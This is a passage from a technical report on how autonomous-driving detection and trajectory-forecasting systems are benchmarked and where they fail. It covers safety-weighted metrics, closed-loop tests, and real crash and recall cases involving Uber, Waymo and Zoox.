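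Rain also makes long-range detection more important because cars need more distance to stop. In the earlier 40 mph example, the wet-road stopping distance is 49 metres, which is at the edge of the nuScenes range.

### Rare and unknown objects

A conventional detector can report only the classes it has learned, and it learns rare ones from few examples. The low score for construction vehicles fits this pattern, although shape matters too. Fong and colleagues found that these vehicles varied in size more than any other class.

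CODA, a 2022 dataset of 1,500 real road scenes, focuses on unusual objects. Detectors trained on ordinary driving datasets had an average detection rate of no more than 12.8% on these objects. Ordinary benchmarks barely measure this weakness. nuScenes labels 23 classes of object but scores detectors on only ten groups, which exclude wheelchair users, pushchairs, animals and debris, so missing these does not lower a detector's score.

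One response is to detect objects from a written description. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) uses SAM3, a model that takes the name of an object and outlines it in an image. Engineers can add a class by typing its name, but they still have to think of it beforehand. Another response is to estimate which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, so that a planner can steer around an object without identifying it. Li and colleagues trained STELLAR to do this as well as to predict bounding boxes.

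### Sensors that disagree

If lidar indicates a pedestrian where the camera shows none, the software has to decide which sensor to trust. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* describes an experiment in which researchers checked each of CenterPoint's lidar boxes against SAM3's outlines in the camera images, which could confirm the box, contradict it or provide no evidence. They multiplied the confidence of unconfirmed boxes by 0.85 or 0.60. CenterPoint's mAP rose from 59.6 to 63.0 with no extra training, roughly half the gain from a system that learns to combine the two sensors.

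Whether SAM3 had outlined an object of the same class mattered much more than exactly how boxes were matched to outlines. Whether it did so depended on visibility, which is worrying for dark streets. If only the lidar picks up a pedestrian, the check could push a correct detection below the threshold, yet mAP could still rise because the check removes false detections elsewhere.

Kaul and colleagues' results suggest a similar trade-off. On nuScenes, BEVFusion produced 3,440 phantom cars, compared with CenterPoint's 40,172, but it missed 3,865 real cars at some point, while CenterPoint missed 3,554. The comparison does not prove that combining sensors causes misses, because a confidence score of 0.1 can mean different things in different detectors.

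Benchmarks also exclude some disagreements between sensors that a robotaxi may encounter in service. The nuScenes team discarded scenes in which it could not synchronize the camera and lidar, and corrected for sensors that had shifted out of position.

### Errors in the labels

If annotators overlook a pedestrian, the benchmark counts a correct detection of her as a false positive and does not penalise a detector that misses her. If 2% of objects were unlabelled, a perfect detector would have a precision of 98%, because its detections of those real objects would be counted as false positives.

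Kang and colleagues audited the Lyft Level 5 driving dataset in 2022 and found at least one missing box in more than 70% of its validation scenes. Fong and colleagues report that the labelling company Scale AI checked the nuScenes labels several times, using undocumented methods, before they did their own checks. They inspected every object track and watched videos of each scene, which exposed several missing labels. They call the final labels highly accurate but give no error rate.

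Larger datasets are impractical to check by hand. Most of STELLAR's training labels came from a separate model, which had the advantage of using later frames as well as earlier ones. If that model consistently misses some kind of object, the detector may never learn to find it. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by then training the detector on 600,000 human-labeled segments. They give the quality of the automatic labels as one likely reason that adding data brought diminishing gains.

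### Weighting an error by its danger

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by its effect on driving. They trained a neural planner to estimate where a car will go over the next few seconds. It makes one forecast from the labelled objects and another from the detector's output. The score, called PKL, adds up the difference between the two at each future moment t:

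PKL = Σ D( p(position at t, given the true objects) ‖ p(position at t, given the detected objects) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero if the two are identical. In the worked example, suppose the planner gives a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on when it has the pedestrian's position, but only 10% to stopping and 90% to driving on when Detector B misses her. For a single moment, D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or 1.76. If Detector A misses the parked car, and this only shifts the probabilities of two possible paths from 90% and 10% to 88% and 12%, D is 0.002.

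To test PKL, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, choosing them by distance or by speed. NDS stayed about the same whichever vehicles they deleted, while PKL scores were worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. For 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed, they also asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses, although, judging by some comments, not everyone seemed to have understood the task.

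PKL reflects any flaws in the planner used to compute it. If the planner has not learned to stop for pedestrians, PKL will rate a missed pedestrian as harmless. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that scores from different planners are not comparable. The planner used by Philion and colleagues also receives boxes without their classes, so PKL measures how much the plan changes, but not who would get hurt.

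Kaul and colleagues avoid the planner and calculate how hard the car would have to brake for a missed object. For a stationary object at distance R, this amounts to solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for the braking rate a:

a = v² / 2(R − v·t)

Assuming a response time of 0.3 seconds, they calculate that the pedestrian at 15 metres requires braking at 5.4 m/s², which they class as critical, and the parked car at 45 metres requires 1.5 m/s², which they class as safe. Across their two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the danger thresholds. However, their filter does not account for lanes, and about 90% of the "critical" missed cars in nuScenes were not in the recording car's path. They recommend the method for finding cases to examine, not for certifying a detector.

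The safety metric that Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, proposed in December 2025 adds the likely injury. Each object has a criticality c, based on how soon and how closely it and the car will meet. For a missed object, the weight w is c times the severity of a collision. The object score is:

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

The worst miss comes first and counts 16 times, so a large number of harmless successes cannot easily outweigh it. EPSM combines this score with a lane-detection score, which the example leaves out.

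In the example, the car would reach the pedestrian in 1.3 seconds. EPSM's time curve gives this a criticality of 0.97, and its injury formula gives a 40-year-old struck at 25 mph a severity of 0.45. If the scene contains only her and the parked car, Detector B scores about 0.64. Detector A probably stays close to 1, because hitting a parked car at that speed is unlikely to injure the occupants badly.

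| Measure | Detector A (misses distant parked cars) | Detector B (misses nearby pedestrians) |
|---|---|---|
| mAP over the whole test | 90 | 90 |
| PKL for one missed object at one moment (lower is better) | 0.002 | 1.76 |
| Braking needed for one missed object | 1.5 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| EPSM object score for one scene (higher is better) | About 1 | 0.64 |

The EPSM result needs some caution. EPSM's rule for pedestrians assigns full criticality only within about 5 or 6 metres, the distance a person walks in four seconds, so the calculation for the woman at 15 metres uses the curve for vehicles instead. The injury formula also raises the risk with age, so a nine-year-old in the same position would have a severity of only 0.28. Missing her would leave Detector B with a better score, 0.78, a ranking few people would accept. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable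 Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a measure of criticality for pedestrians and cyclists that focuses on how uncertain their movements are.

An older metric from the same university group is much harsher. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a KITTI scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections. The detector has a precision of 100% and a detection rate of 56%, but its safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car would probably kill.

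Researchers have tested few of these metrics against collisions. Liao and colleagues tested NDS-USC, which adds to NDS a check that each box covers the side of the object facing the car and is not too far away. Its correlation with the collision rate in simulation was 0.925, compared with 0.806 for NDS and 0.699 for mAP. But the added check applies only to objects the detector found. NDS-USC would give Detectors A and B the same score if their boxes were equally accurate, so a strong correlation across a set of detectors does not guarantee that a metric will reveal a particular dangerous weakness.

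### Public detectors and recorded drives

Benchmark scores do not measure the miss rate of any robotaxi on the road. The nuScenes training set has 28,130 labelled samples, while STELLAR was trained on about 1,800 times as many examples. Even STELLAR's benchmark result comes from a version that Li and colleagues adjusted to the Waymo Open Dataset. Deployed detectors may do better because they have more data and better sensors, or worse because they must run quickly on the car's own computer.

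The labels in nuScenes are also too infrequent to capture short gaps in detection. They come twice a second, so a one-second miss, which is long enough to cause a collision in the earlier calculations, spans only about two labelled frames.

A recorded car also follows the same path whatever the detector reports. Kaul and colleagues examined an Argoverse 2 recording in which BEVFusion had no detection matching a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The braking requirement peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s² and then fell to zero, because both vehicles slowed down and stopped. A car relying on BEVFusion, unlike the recorded one, might have kept going.

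## Forecasting benchmarks: which movements are misjudged

A car can detect every road user and still hit one if it misjudges that road user's path. Forecasting benchmarks test path prediction separately from detection. They give a forecasting model a map and a short recording of traffic, then compare its forecasts with what the road users did next. The two main datasets are Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes Argoverse 2 as 250,000 scenarios from six cities, with five seconds of history and six seconds to forecast. Waymo's dataset has one second of history and eight seconds to forecast, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

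### Displacement errors, miss rates and probabilities

The basic measure is the distance between the forecast position and the true one. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over T moments, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment:

ADE = (1/T) Σ |forecast position at t − true position at t|

FDE = |forecast position at T − true position at T|

A pedestrian at the kerb may wait or cross, so most benchmarks accept k forecast paths, usually six, and score only the closest:

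minADE = the smallest ADE among the k paths

minFDE = the smallest FDE among the k paths

The miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the k predicted paths ends close enough to the true position. On nuScenes the limit is 2 metres, while Waymo's limits vary with speed and how far ahead the forecast reaches.

None of these scores depends on the probabilities that the forecaster gives its paths. Argoverse 2 has another score that does, brier-minFDE, where p is the probability of the closest path:

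brier-minFDE = minFDE + (1 − p)²

Waymo officially ranks forecasters by applying mAP, the detection score, to their forecast paths. A forecaster scores well if the paths it is most confident in are the ones that match the actual movement.

### A good score that misleads the planner

Suppose the forecaster outputs six paths for a woman standing on the kerb. It gives a 70% probability to her waiting there, 25% in total to four paths along the pavement, and 5% to her crossing straight over. She crosses at 1.4 metres per second. After six seconds she is 8.4 metres from where she stood and 10 centimetres from the end of the forecast crossing path.

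| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| minFDE over six paths | 0.1 m |
| Miss, with a 2-metre limit | No |
| FDE of the likeliest path | 8.4 m |
| brier-minFDE | 1.0 |

The best-of-six error is close to zero, but a planner that follows only the most likely path treats her as stationary and holds the car's speed. The planner in the first worked example, which accounted for every path, would slow for a 5% chance of crossing, so whether the forecast is adequate or dangerous can depend on the planner.

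Brier-minFDE penalises the low probability, but by at most 1. A forecaster that gave 90% probability to a path ending 99 centimetres off would also score 1.0, although its error would matter far less to the woman.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mode-as-Sequence*, published test results for their own forecaster, ModeSeq, and its rivals:

| Test | Forecaster | minFDE, six forecasts | Miss rate |
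|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, single road users | ModeSeq | 1.26 m | 14% |
| Argoverse 2, single road users | QCNet | 1.29 m | 16% |
| Waymo, single road users | ModeSeq | 1.08 m | 12% |
| Waymo, single road users | MTR v3 (several models combined, with lidar) | 1.11 m | 11% |
| Waymo, interacting road users | Parallel ModeSeq | 1.69 m | 38% |
| Waymo, interacting road users | RMP YOLO | 2.11 m | 42% |

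The Waymo errors are averages of results at three, five and eight seconds, so they are not comparable with the six-second errors on Argoverse 2.

The last two rows come from Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, in which a single forecast has to be right about all the interacting road users at once. If two road users each had an independent 12% chance of a miss, at least one would be missed 23% of the time, but the lowest miss rate in the challenge was 38%. Part of the excess comes from the stricter rule, since it counts as a miss if the first forecast is right about only one driver and the third is right about only the other. Still, forecasters do much worse in these scenes, where one driver's choice depends on another's.

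The leading entries on the single-road-user tests are now very close. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) noted that less than 15 centimetres separated the top 100 entries on Argoverse 2, and 8 centimetres separated the top 20 on Waymo's leaderboard. Gains on Argoverse 2's multi-agent test are similarly small, and *IMR* (2026) claimed a new best by 0.06.

### Hidden intentions and several plausible futures

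Sensors do not record what a driver intends to do. A car approaching a junction without signalling may look the same whether it is about to turn or go straight on, so a forecasting model can include the right path among its predictions and still rank it too low.

*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) evaluates forecasts for 24,984 road users from the Argoverse 2 test set. When only the path rated likeliest counted, the final-error score was 4.59. That score includes a probability penalty of at most 1, so the path ended at least 3.59 metres from the true position on average. The best of QCNet's six paths ended 1.29 metres away. The two figures may come from different forecasters, and the best of six paths can never be worse than the first choice, but a gap this large suggests that forecasters often predict a good path without ranking it first.

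Training contributes to the problem because each recorded scene has only one outcome. Under the usual "winner-take-all" method, the forecaster learns mainly from whichever of its predicted paths came closest to the recorded one. Zhou and colleagues say this often produces near-duplicate paths with confidences that are hard to tell apart. They changed the rule so that the first path in the list to come close enough counts as correct, and every later one counts as wrong even if it is closer.

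On Waymo's validation data, the new rule lowered the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6% and raised mAP from 0.409 to 0.420. It also raised minADE by 1.4 centimetres, so a leaderboard sorted by minADE would have placed it below the old one despite its better confidence ranking.

### Rare manoeuvres

Most recorded driving is steady motion in a lane, so forecasters train on few examples of anything else. Researchers often identify these rare "long-tail" cases by how hard they are to predict. *CDKFormer* (2025) describes two common ways to measure this difficulty, using the error of either a Kalman filter (a simple method that extrapolates current motion) or a trained forecaster.

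Forecasters tend to err by predicting ordinary motion. *SAIL* (2026) shows examples from nuScenes in which forecasters placed a hard-braking vehicle beyond where it stopped. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows its own model forecasting that a car would drive forward when it was about to reverse on a two-way road. Both papers' examples are hand-picked and do not give failure rates.

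Bouzidi and colleagues tested forecasters on harder scenes from nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives with a simulator. They picked 50 scenes in which the recording car and another road user were due to reach the same point within three seconds of each other. Wayformer's minFDE rose from 1.23 metres across nuPlan's validation data to 1.95 metres in these scenes, and MTR's rose from 1.43 to 2.20 metres. Neither forecaster was trained on nuPlan, so unfamiliar data alone cannot explain the rise.

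### Unfamiliar road layouts

Forecasters also learn the streets in their training data. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested three forecasters trained on the first Argoverse dataset, which covers parts of Pittsburgh and Miami. They bent the roads in its scenes into a single turn, a double turn or a series of ripples, and moved the vehicles' past positions to match. They also slowed any vehicle that was going too fast for the new curve, using the limit

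v_max = √(μgR)

where μ is tyre friction, g is gravity and R is the radius of the bend. With their friction value of 0.7, a bend of 20 metres' radius allows about 26 mph.

For each scene, the researchers then searched for the bend that pushed the most forecast points off the road. On the original roads, the three forecasters predicted that a vehicle would leave the road in 1% to 2% of scenes, mostly because of errors in the map. On the altered roads, they did so in 63%, 66% and 82% of scenes. A rule-based method that follows the centre of the lane did so in 0% of scenes on the same altered roads, so a vehicle could have driven them.

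Because the search chose the worst bend for every scene, those percentages can't be used to estimate the failure rate in a new city. But Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for layouts similar to the altered scenes, and found real places where a forecaster predicted off-road paths. Further training on the altered scenes cut the share of scenes with an off-road forecast by about 30%, so most of the failures remained.

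### Faulty tracks

Benchmarks usually supply clean motion histories, but a car's forecaster has to use the tracker's output. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic et al., 2026) lists the usual faults as jittery positions, missed detections and confusion between neighbouring people. Small errors grow with time. If the tracker overestimates a cyclist's speed by 0.5 metres per second, extrapolating that speed for six seconds puts the cyclist 3 metres too far ahead, enough to count as a miss under a 2-metre limit.

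*HiMAP* (2026) reports that most published trackers score below 72% on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker gives an object the same identity. Yet nearly all forecasting methods assume reliable tracks.

An earlier experiment, in *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021), deleted up to about 60% of the points in each vehicle's history. This raised the miss rates of two forecasters by 30% to 40% of their original values, and that of the paper's own model by 3.6%. All three had been trained on histories with random gaps, so a forecaster trained only on complete histories might do worse.

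Random gaps are also easier to handle than most real ones. Da Silva Martins and colleagues point out that errors, like missed detections, are likely to persist from one moment to the next. They trained forecasters on such drifting errors and gave them an estimate of how uncertain each past position was. This made the forecasts more accurate and their stated uncertainty more reliable, though the recordings showed pedestrians filmed by fixed cameras rather than from a car.

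Swapped identities may do less damage to some forecasters. *SHARP* (2026) simulated them by removing the links between a road user's earlier and later positions, and its forecaster still worked well because it could still use the positions of all road users.

### Interaction with the driverless car

A driverless car's movements affect what other people do. If its forecaster predicts that a merging driver will give way, the car may keep its speed, and the driver may then have to give way. If the forecaster predicts that the driver will pull out, the car brakes and the driver pulls out. In a recording, the car's movements are already fixed, so the merging driver does the same thing whatever the forecaster predicts.

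*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by connecting eight forecasters to two planners in a traffic simulator where other road users reacted to the car. Each experiment tested every forecaster in 50 scenarios. The driving score combined speed, smoothness and how often the car came within a metre of someone.

A forecaster's ADE on recordings from the simulator did not correlate significantly with its driving score. With one planner, larger errors even appeared to go with higher scores. ADE measured while the car was driving, however, correlated strongly with the score for both planners. Tran and colleagues calculated that the car's influence on other road users accounted for 77% of the mismatch with one planner and 70% with the other. The size of the effect depends on how realistically the simulated drivers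 react, so these percentages may not hold on real streets.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A test on recordings is open-loop, because the forecasts have no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner uses the forecasts, the car moves, and the next forecast starts from the new situation. An open-loop score can miss serious faults. *PLOP* (2020) gives the example of a system that ignores traffic lights. In a closed-loop test it would drive through the junction, but on recordings it would be penalised only in the few frames where the car should start braking.

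Bouzidi and colleagues ran their 50 nuPlan scenes in a closed loop with two planners. One used only the most likely path of each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared a separate response to each of several forecast paths and delayed choosing among them as long as possible. They also made smaller versions of the forecasters and included a perfect forecaster that returned the recorded future.

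| Forecaster | Parameters | minFDE on nuPlan recordings | Collisions, likeliest-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | – | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 1.43 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 1.43 m | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 1.23 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 1.23 m | 10% | 4% |
| Simple extrapolation | – | 4.3 to 7.9 m | 18% | 4% |

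MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR. With the contingency planner, it had one collision in 50 scenes and MTR had four, but these numbers are too small to show that the smaller model is safer. In the first row, the likeliest-path planner collided in six scenes even with perfect forecasts, so forecasting errors cannot have caused those collisions.

Accuracy did matter at the bottom of the range. On nuPlan's overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, simple extrapolation with the contingency planner reached 0.75, while the trained forecasters scored between 0.79 and 0.85. Among the trained forecasters, a few more centimetres of accuracy made no consistent difference. The other road users in these simulations followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car, so the test leaves out the car's influence on them, which Tran and colleagues found so important.

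A more accurate forecaster may also make a car drive worse because it takes longer to run. When Tran and colleagues ran their simulation in real time, their simplest forecaster, which assumes constant velocity and takes a millisecond to run, had a driving score of 0.75. HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.62. When the researchers slowed the simulation thirtyfold, both scored about 0.76. Faster computers should narrow the gap.

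Bouzidi and colleagues found that the likeliest-path planner drove jerkily when forecasts jumped from one moment to the next, while Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such jumps and driving performance. The difference may come from the planners, since one that commits to a single path has to change its plan whenever a different path becomes the likeliest.

### Long-tail tests of end-to-end systems

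An end-to-end system may not output forecasts for other road users, so newer benchmarks score the path it proposes for the car itself. Closeness to a human driver's path is also a poor guide to how well such a system drives. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) examined a driving model in simulation and found that its plans were a median of 1.2 metres from the human path in runs that ended in a collision, and 2.0 metres in completed runs.

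Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo benchmark, replaced distance with human judgment. They selected 4,021 driving segments of a kind that makes up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, including debris on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the way. For each scene in the scored sets, raters gave three possible paths marks from 0 to 10. A proposed path that stays close to a rated one receives its mark s. Farther away, the mark shrinks:

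score = s × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance, and the formula applies when r is above 1. At r = 1.2, a mark of 10 falls to 6.3. The proposed path is given the best result from the three comparisons, and no score can fall below 4.

Poutine, the best of the systems described from the 2025 challenge, averaged 7.99, and most of the others scored between 7.5 and 7.8. Because of the scoring floor, a system could in principle average 8 by driving perfectly in two-thirds of the scenes and choosing a path far from anything the raters had marked in the rest. Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between this score and ADE across 19 entries. One system, WayNet, had one of the lowest displacement errors but a much lower rating than most.

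*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) describes a newer dataset of 1,000 nine-second scenarios that include road closures, accidents and bad weather. Both benchmarks are still open-loop, so neither tests whether a system can recover from its own mistake.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A planner that weighs risks needs well-calibrated forecasts. The usual test of calibration sorts forecasts into groups of similar probability and compares the average probability in each group with the observed frequency:

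expected calibration error = Σ (share of forecasts in the group) × |average probability − observed frequency|

If crossings forecast at 20% happen 30% of the time, that group contributes a gap of 0.10.

Benchmarks do little to reward accurate probabilities. Zhou and colleagues don't require the confidences of the six paths to add up to 1, because they consider the ranking sufficient for planning. But the ranking is not enough for the expected-penalty planner, which holds speed when crossing has a 1% probability and slows at 5%, even if crossing ranks last among the six paths in both cases.

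*CoSel* (2026) reports the calibration of a forecaster tested in simulation on 22 routes. When the forecaster used only the car's own detections, its path probabilities had a calibration error of 0.013. The error was higher, at 0.074, for the collision risks estimated from these forecasts along 15 trial paths in each frame.

The forecaster overestimated high risks and underestimated some risks that it forecast as zero. With roadside sensors added, trial paths with a forecast risk of 75% led to contact 57% of the time. When the system had only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the paths with a forecast risk of zero led to contact with another road user. Adding roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, which suggests that many of these collisions involved road users the car had not detected. A forecaster can be well calibrated for the road users it detects and still badly underestimate the risk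 on a road that appears empty. The trial paths held a constant speed and included many that no planner would choose, so the 7.1% figure does not measure how often a car would collide in normal driving.

Overconfidence also appears in simpler systems. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) trained networks to estimate from camera images whether a small vehicle or a balancing pole would stay safe. The networks typically gave too high a probability to the outcome they rated more likely, and adjusting the probabilities against observed results reduced the problem. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, instead built calibration into the training of trajectory predictors for crowded places, and planning also improved.

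Underconfident forecasts can also be dangerous. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) describes robots that freeze because every path looks risky, and others that drive unsafely because the forecast spreads the risk so thinly that it falls below the planner's threshold. It also cites several studies in which collisions were much less frequent than the planners had estimated, so overconfidence is not universal. It found no systematic comparison of forecast and actual collision rates in closed-loop driving.

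### Public forecasters and deployed cars

None of these results comes from a forecaster used in robotaxis that carry passengers. Even Waymo's baseline for its end-to-end benchmark is a heavily simplified model that was not trained on the company's internal driving data.

The recordings also depend on earlier detection. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) notes that the dataset contains the road users that the sensors on Waymo's cars detected. A pedestrian they missed has no track, so a forecaster cannot be penalized for misjudging her movement. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) started from raw lidar to avoid relying on perfect tracks, but found that simple methods could then exploit the standard metrics. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*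 (2025) still called for a benchmark that tests forecasters under realistic conditions.

Like the headline detection scores, a miss rate gives the same weight to a parked car that pulls away behind the robotaxi as to a child who runs in front of it. Bouzidi and colleagues point out that the public challenges score one forecast per road user at one moment, while a car makes a new forecast many times a second. A mistake that the next forecast corrects therefore counts as much as a more dangerous one that lasts two seconds.

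## Crash and recall files: objects missed, lost or misread

Crash and recall files describe mistakes that companies' own software made on real streets, so they give outsiders more direct evidence of a working robotaxi's errors than benchmarks, which test public detectors and forecasters on recorded drives. But most of the files are brief, and together they cover only a few failures.

### What a recall filing contains

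A safety recall begins when the manufacturer sends NHTSA a Part 573 report. US law requires the report when a company learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety. The company must file even if it has already repaired every car, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Robotaxi recalls usually concern software, which the operator can update without involving customers because it owns the whole fleet.

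The form has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect, the safety risk, the cause, the sequence of events and the remedy. Completed forms for robotaxis are typically three or four pages long. The company writes them itself, does not include sensor logs, video or code, and files nothing about failures that nobody noticed.

Accident investigators can get much more data. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, Uber gave the NTSB the data its test car had recorded, and the NTSB published a timeline of how the automated driving system (ADS) had classified the pedestrian and forecast her path.

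### A pedestrian whose class kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its experimental ADS. The road was dry and had street lighting. A safety driver was at the wheel, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the driver's distraction as the probable cause. But the ADS had also failed to forecast the woman's path.

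Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". It forecast each object's path from its tracking history (where the system had previously detected it) and a goal typical of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. When the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary.

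| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
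| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it treated her as a new object with no past movement. When a class lasted long enough to build up a short history, the forecaster combined that history with the wrong goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane instead of across it. No forecast put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

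The car's radar detected her in plenty of time, when she was roughly 110 metres away and the car was travelling at about 44 mph. The car needed about 38 metres to stop, assuming the half-second response and firm braking used in the earlier stopping-distance examples. A correct forecast two seconds before impact would therefore have left just enough room.

At 1.5 seconds the planner chose a path around her to the right, but at 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's lane and that path no longer worked. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber allowed the ADS, which was limited to a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³. In such an emergency the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, without warning the driver. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would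 cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

When that second ended, the ADS still could not avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision. If the brakes had started to act 1.2 seconds before impact, with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These rough calculations treat her as stationary.

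The NTSB says that the automated driving system never classed her as a pedestrian or forecast her path correctly because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That explains the wrong forecast better than it explains the misclassification. According to the same report, the software could predict such a crossing from a person's speed if it had continuously classed that person as a pedestrian. The bicycle may have confused the classifier, but the report does not establish whether it did. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block.

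Uber changed the forecaster so that it kept an object's history when the object's classification changed, and added mid-block crossing to a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the braking delay and let the ADS brake hard to reduce the force of a collision it could not avoid. Uber then simulated the crash with the new software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. The old software had first detected her more than a second before that point, so the improvement came from better classification and forecasting. Uber ran this test itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other crossings.

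Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off during the crash because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that a separate and much simpler system could have prevented her death. Uber later solved the interference problem and left Volvo's system on.

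### A utility pole with a low damage score

An ADS can also detect an object in the right place but misjudge how serious a collision with it would be. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt, but the car was damaged.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

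- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm that hitting an object would do. An ADS needs some estimate like this to avoid braking for every leaf or plastic bag. In the earlier planning example, where slowing had a penalty of 20, a damage score that cut the collision penalty from 1,000 to 10 would make the planner hold its speed even if it was certain to hit the object. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's planner used the score this way.

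The last condition helps explain how such a fault can go unnoticed. If a fence or a parked car stands beside a pole, the driverless car avoids both, and the pole's low score has no effect. The recall covers software and maps dating back to March 2022, but the filing describes only this collision.

Waymo updated the software on all 672 affected cars to improve their response to poles, and added hard road edges near poles to its maps. It says the map work brought the maps up to its own specifications, so the map of the alley probably did not meet them. Either change could have prevented this collision by removing one of the four conditions. The software update should protect the car in more places, since a road edge on the map helps only where Waymo has added it. The filing lists the cause only as "NR", for "not reported", so it is unclear why the perception system gave a solid wooden pole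 a low score.

### A fallen rider beside a stopped car

Losing track of a person is especially dangerous when a car is about to move off, because the planner may treat the space that person occupies as free. On May 8, 2025, an electric scooter rider hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell right next to it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider, whose minor injuries came from the initial collision.

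Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) states that the company's cars could stop detecting a person lying in certain places immediately beside them. The fault arose when the car was stationary, about to set off or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph). The report's field for the cause repeats this description without explaining the fault. A person lying against the side of a car may be partly outside the sensors' view, and a detector's training data may have included few people in that position, but Zoox mentions neither possibility.

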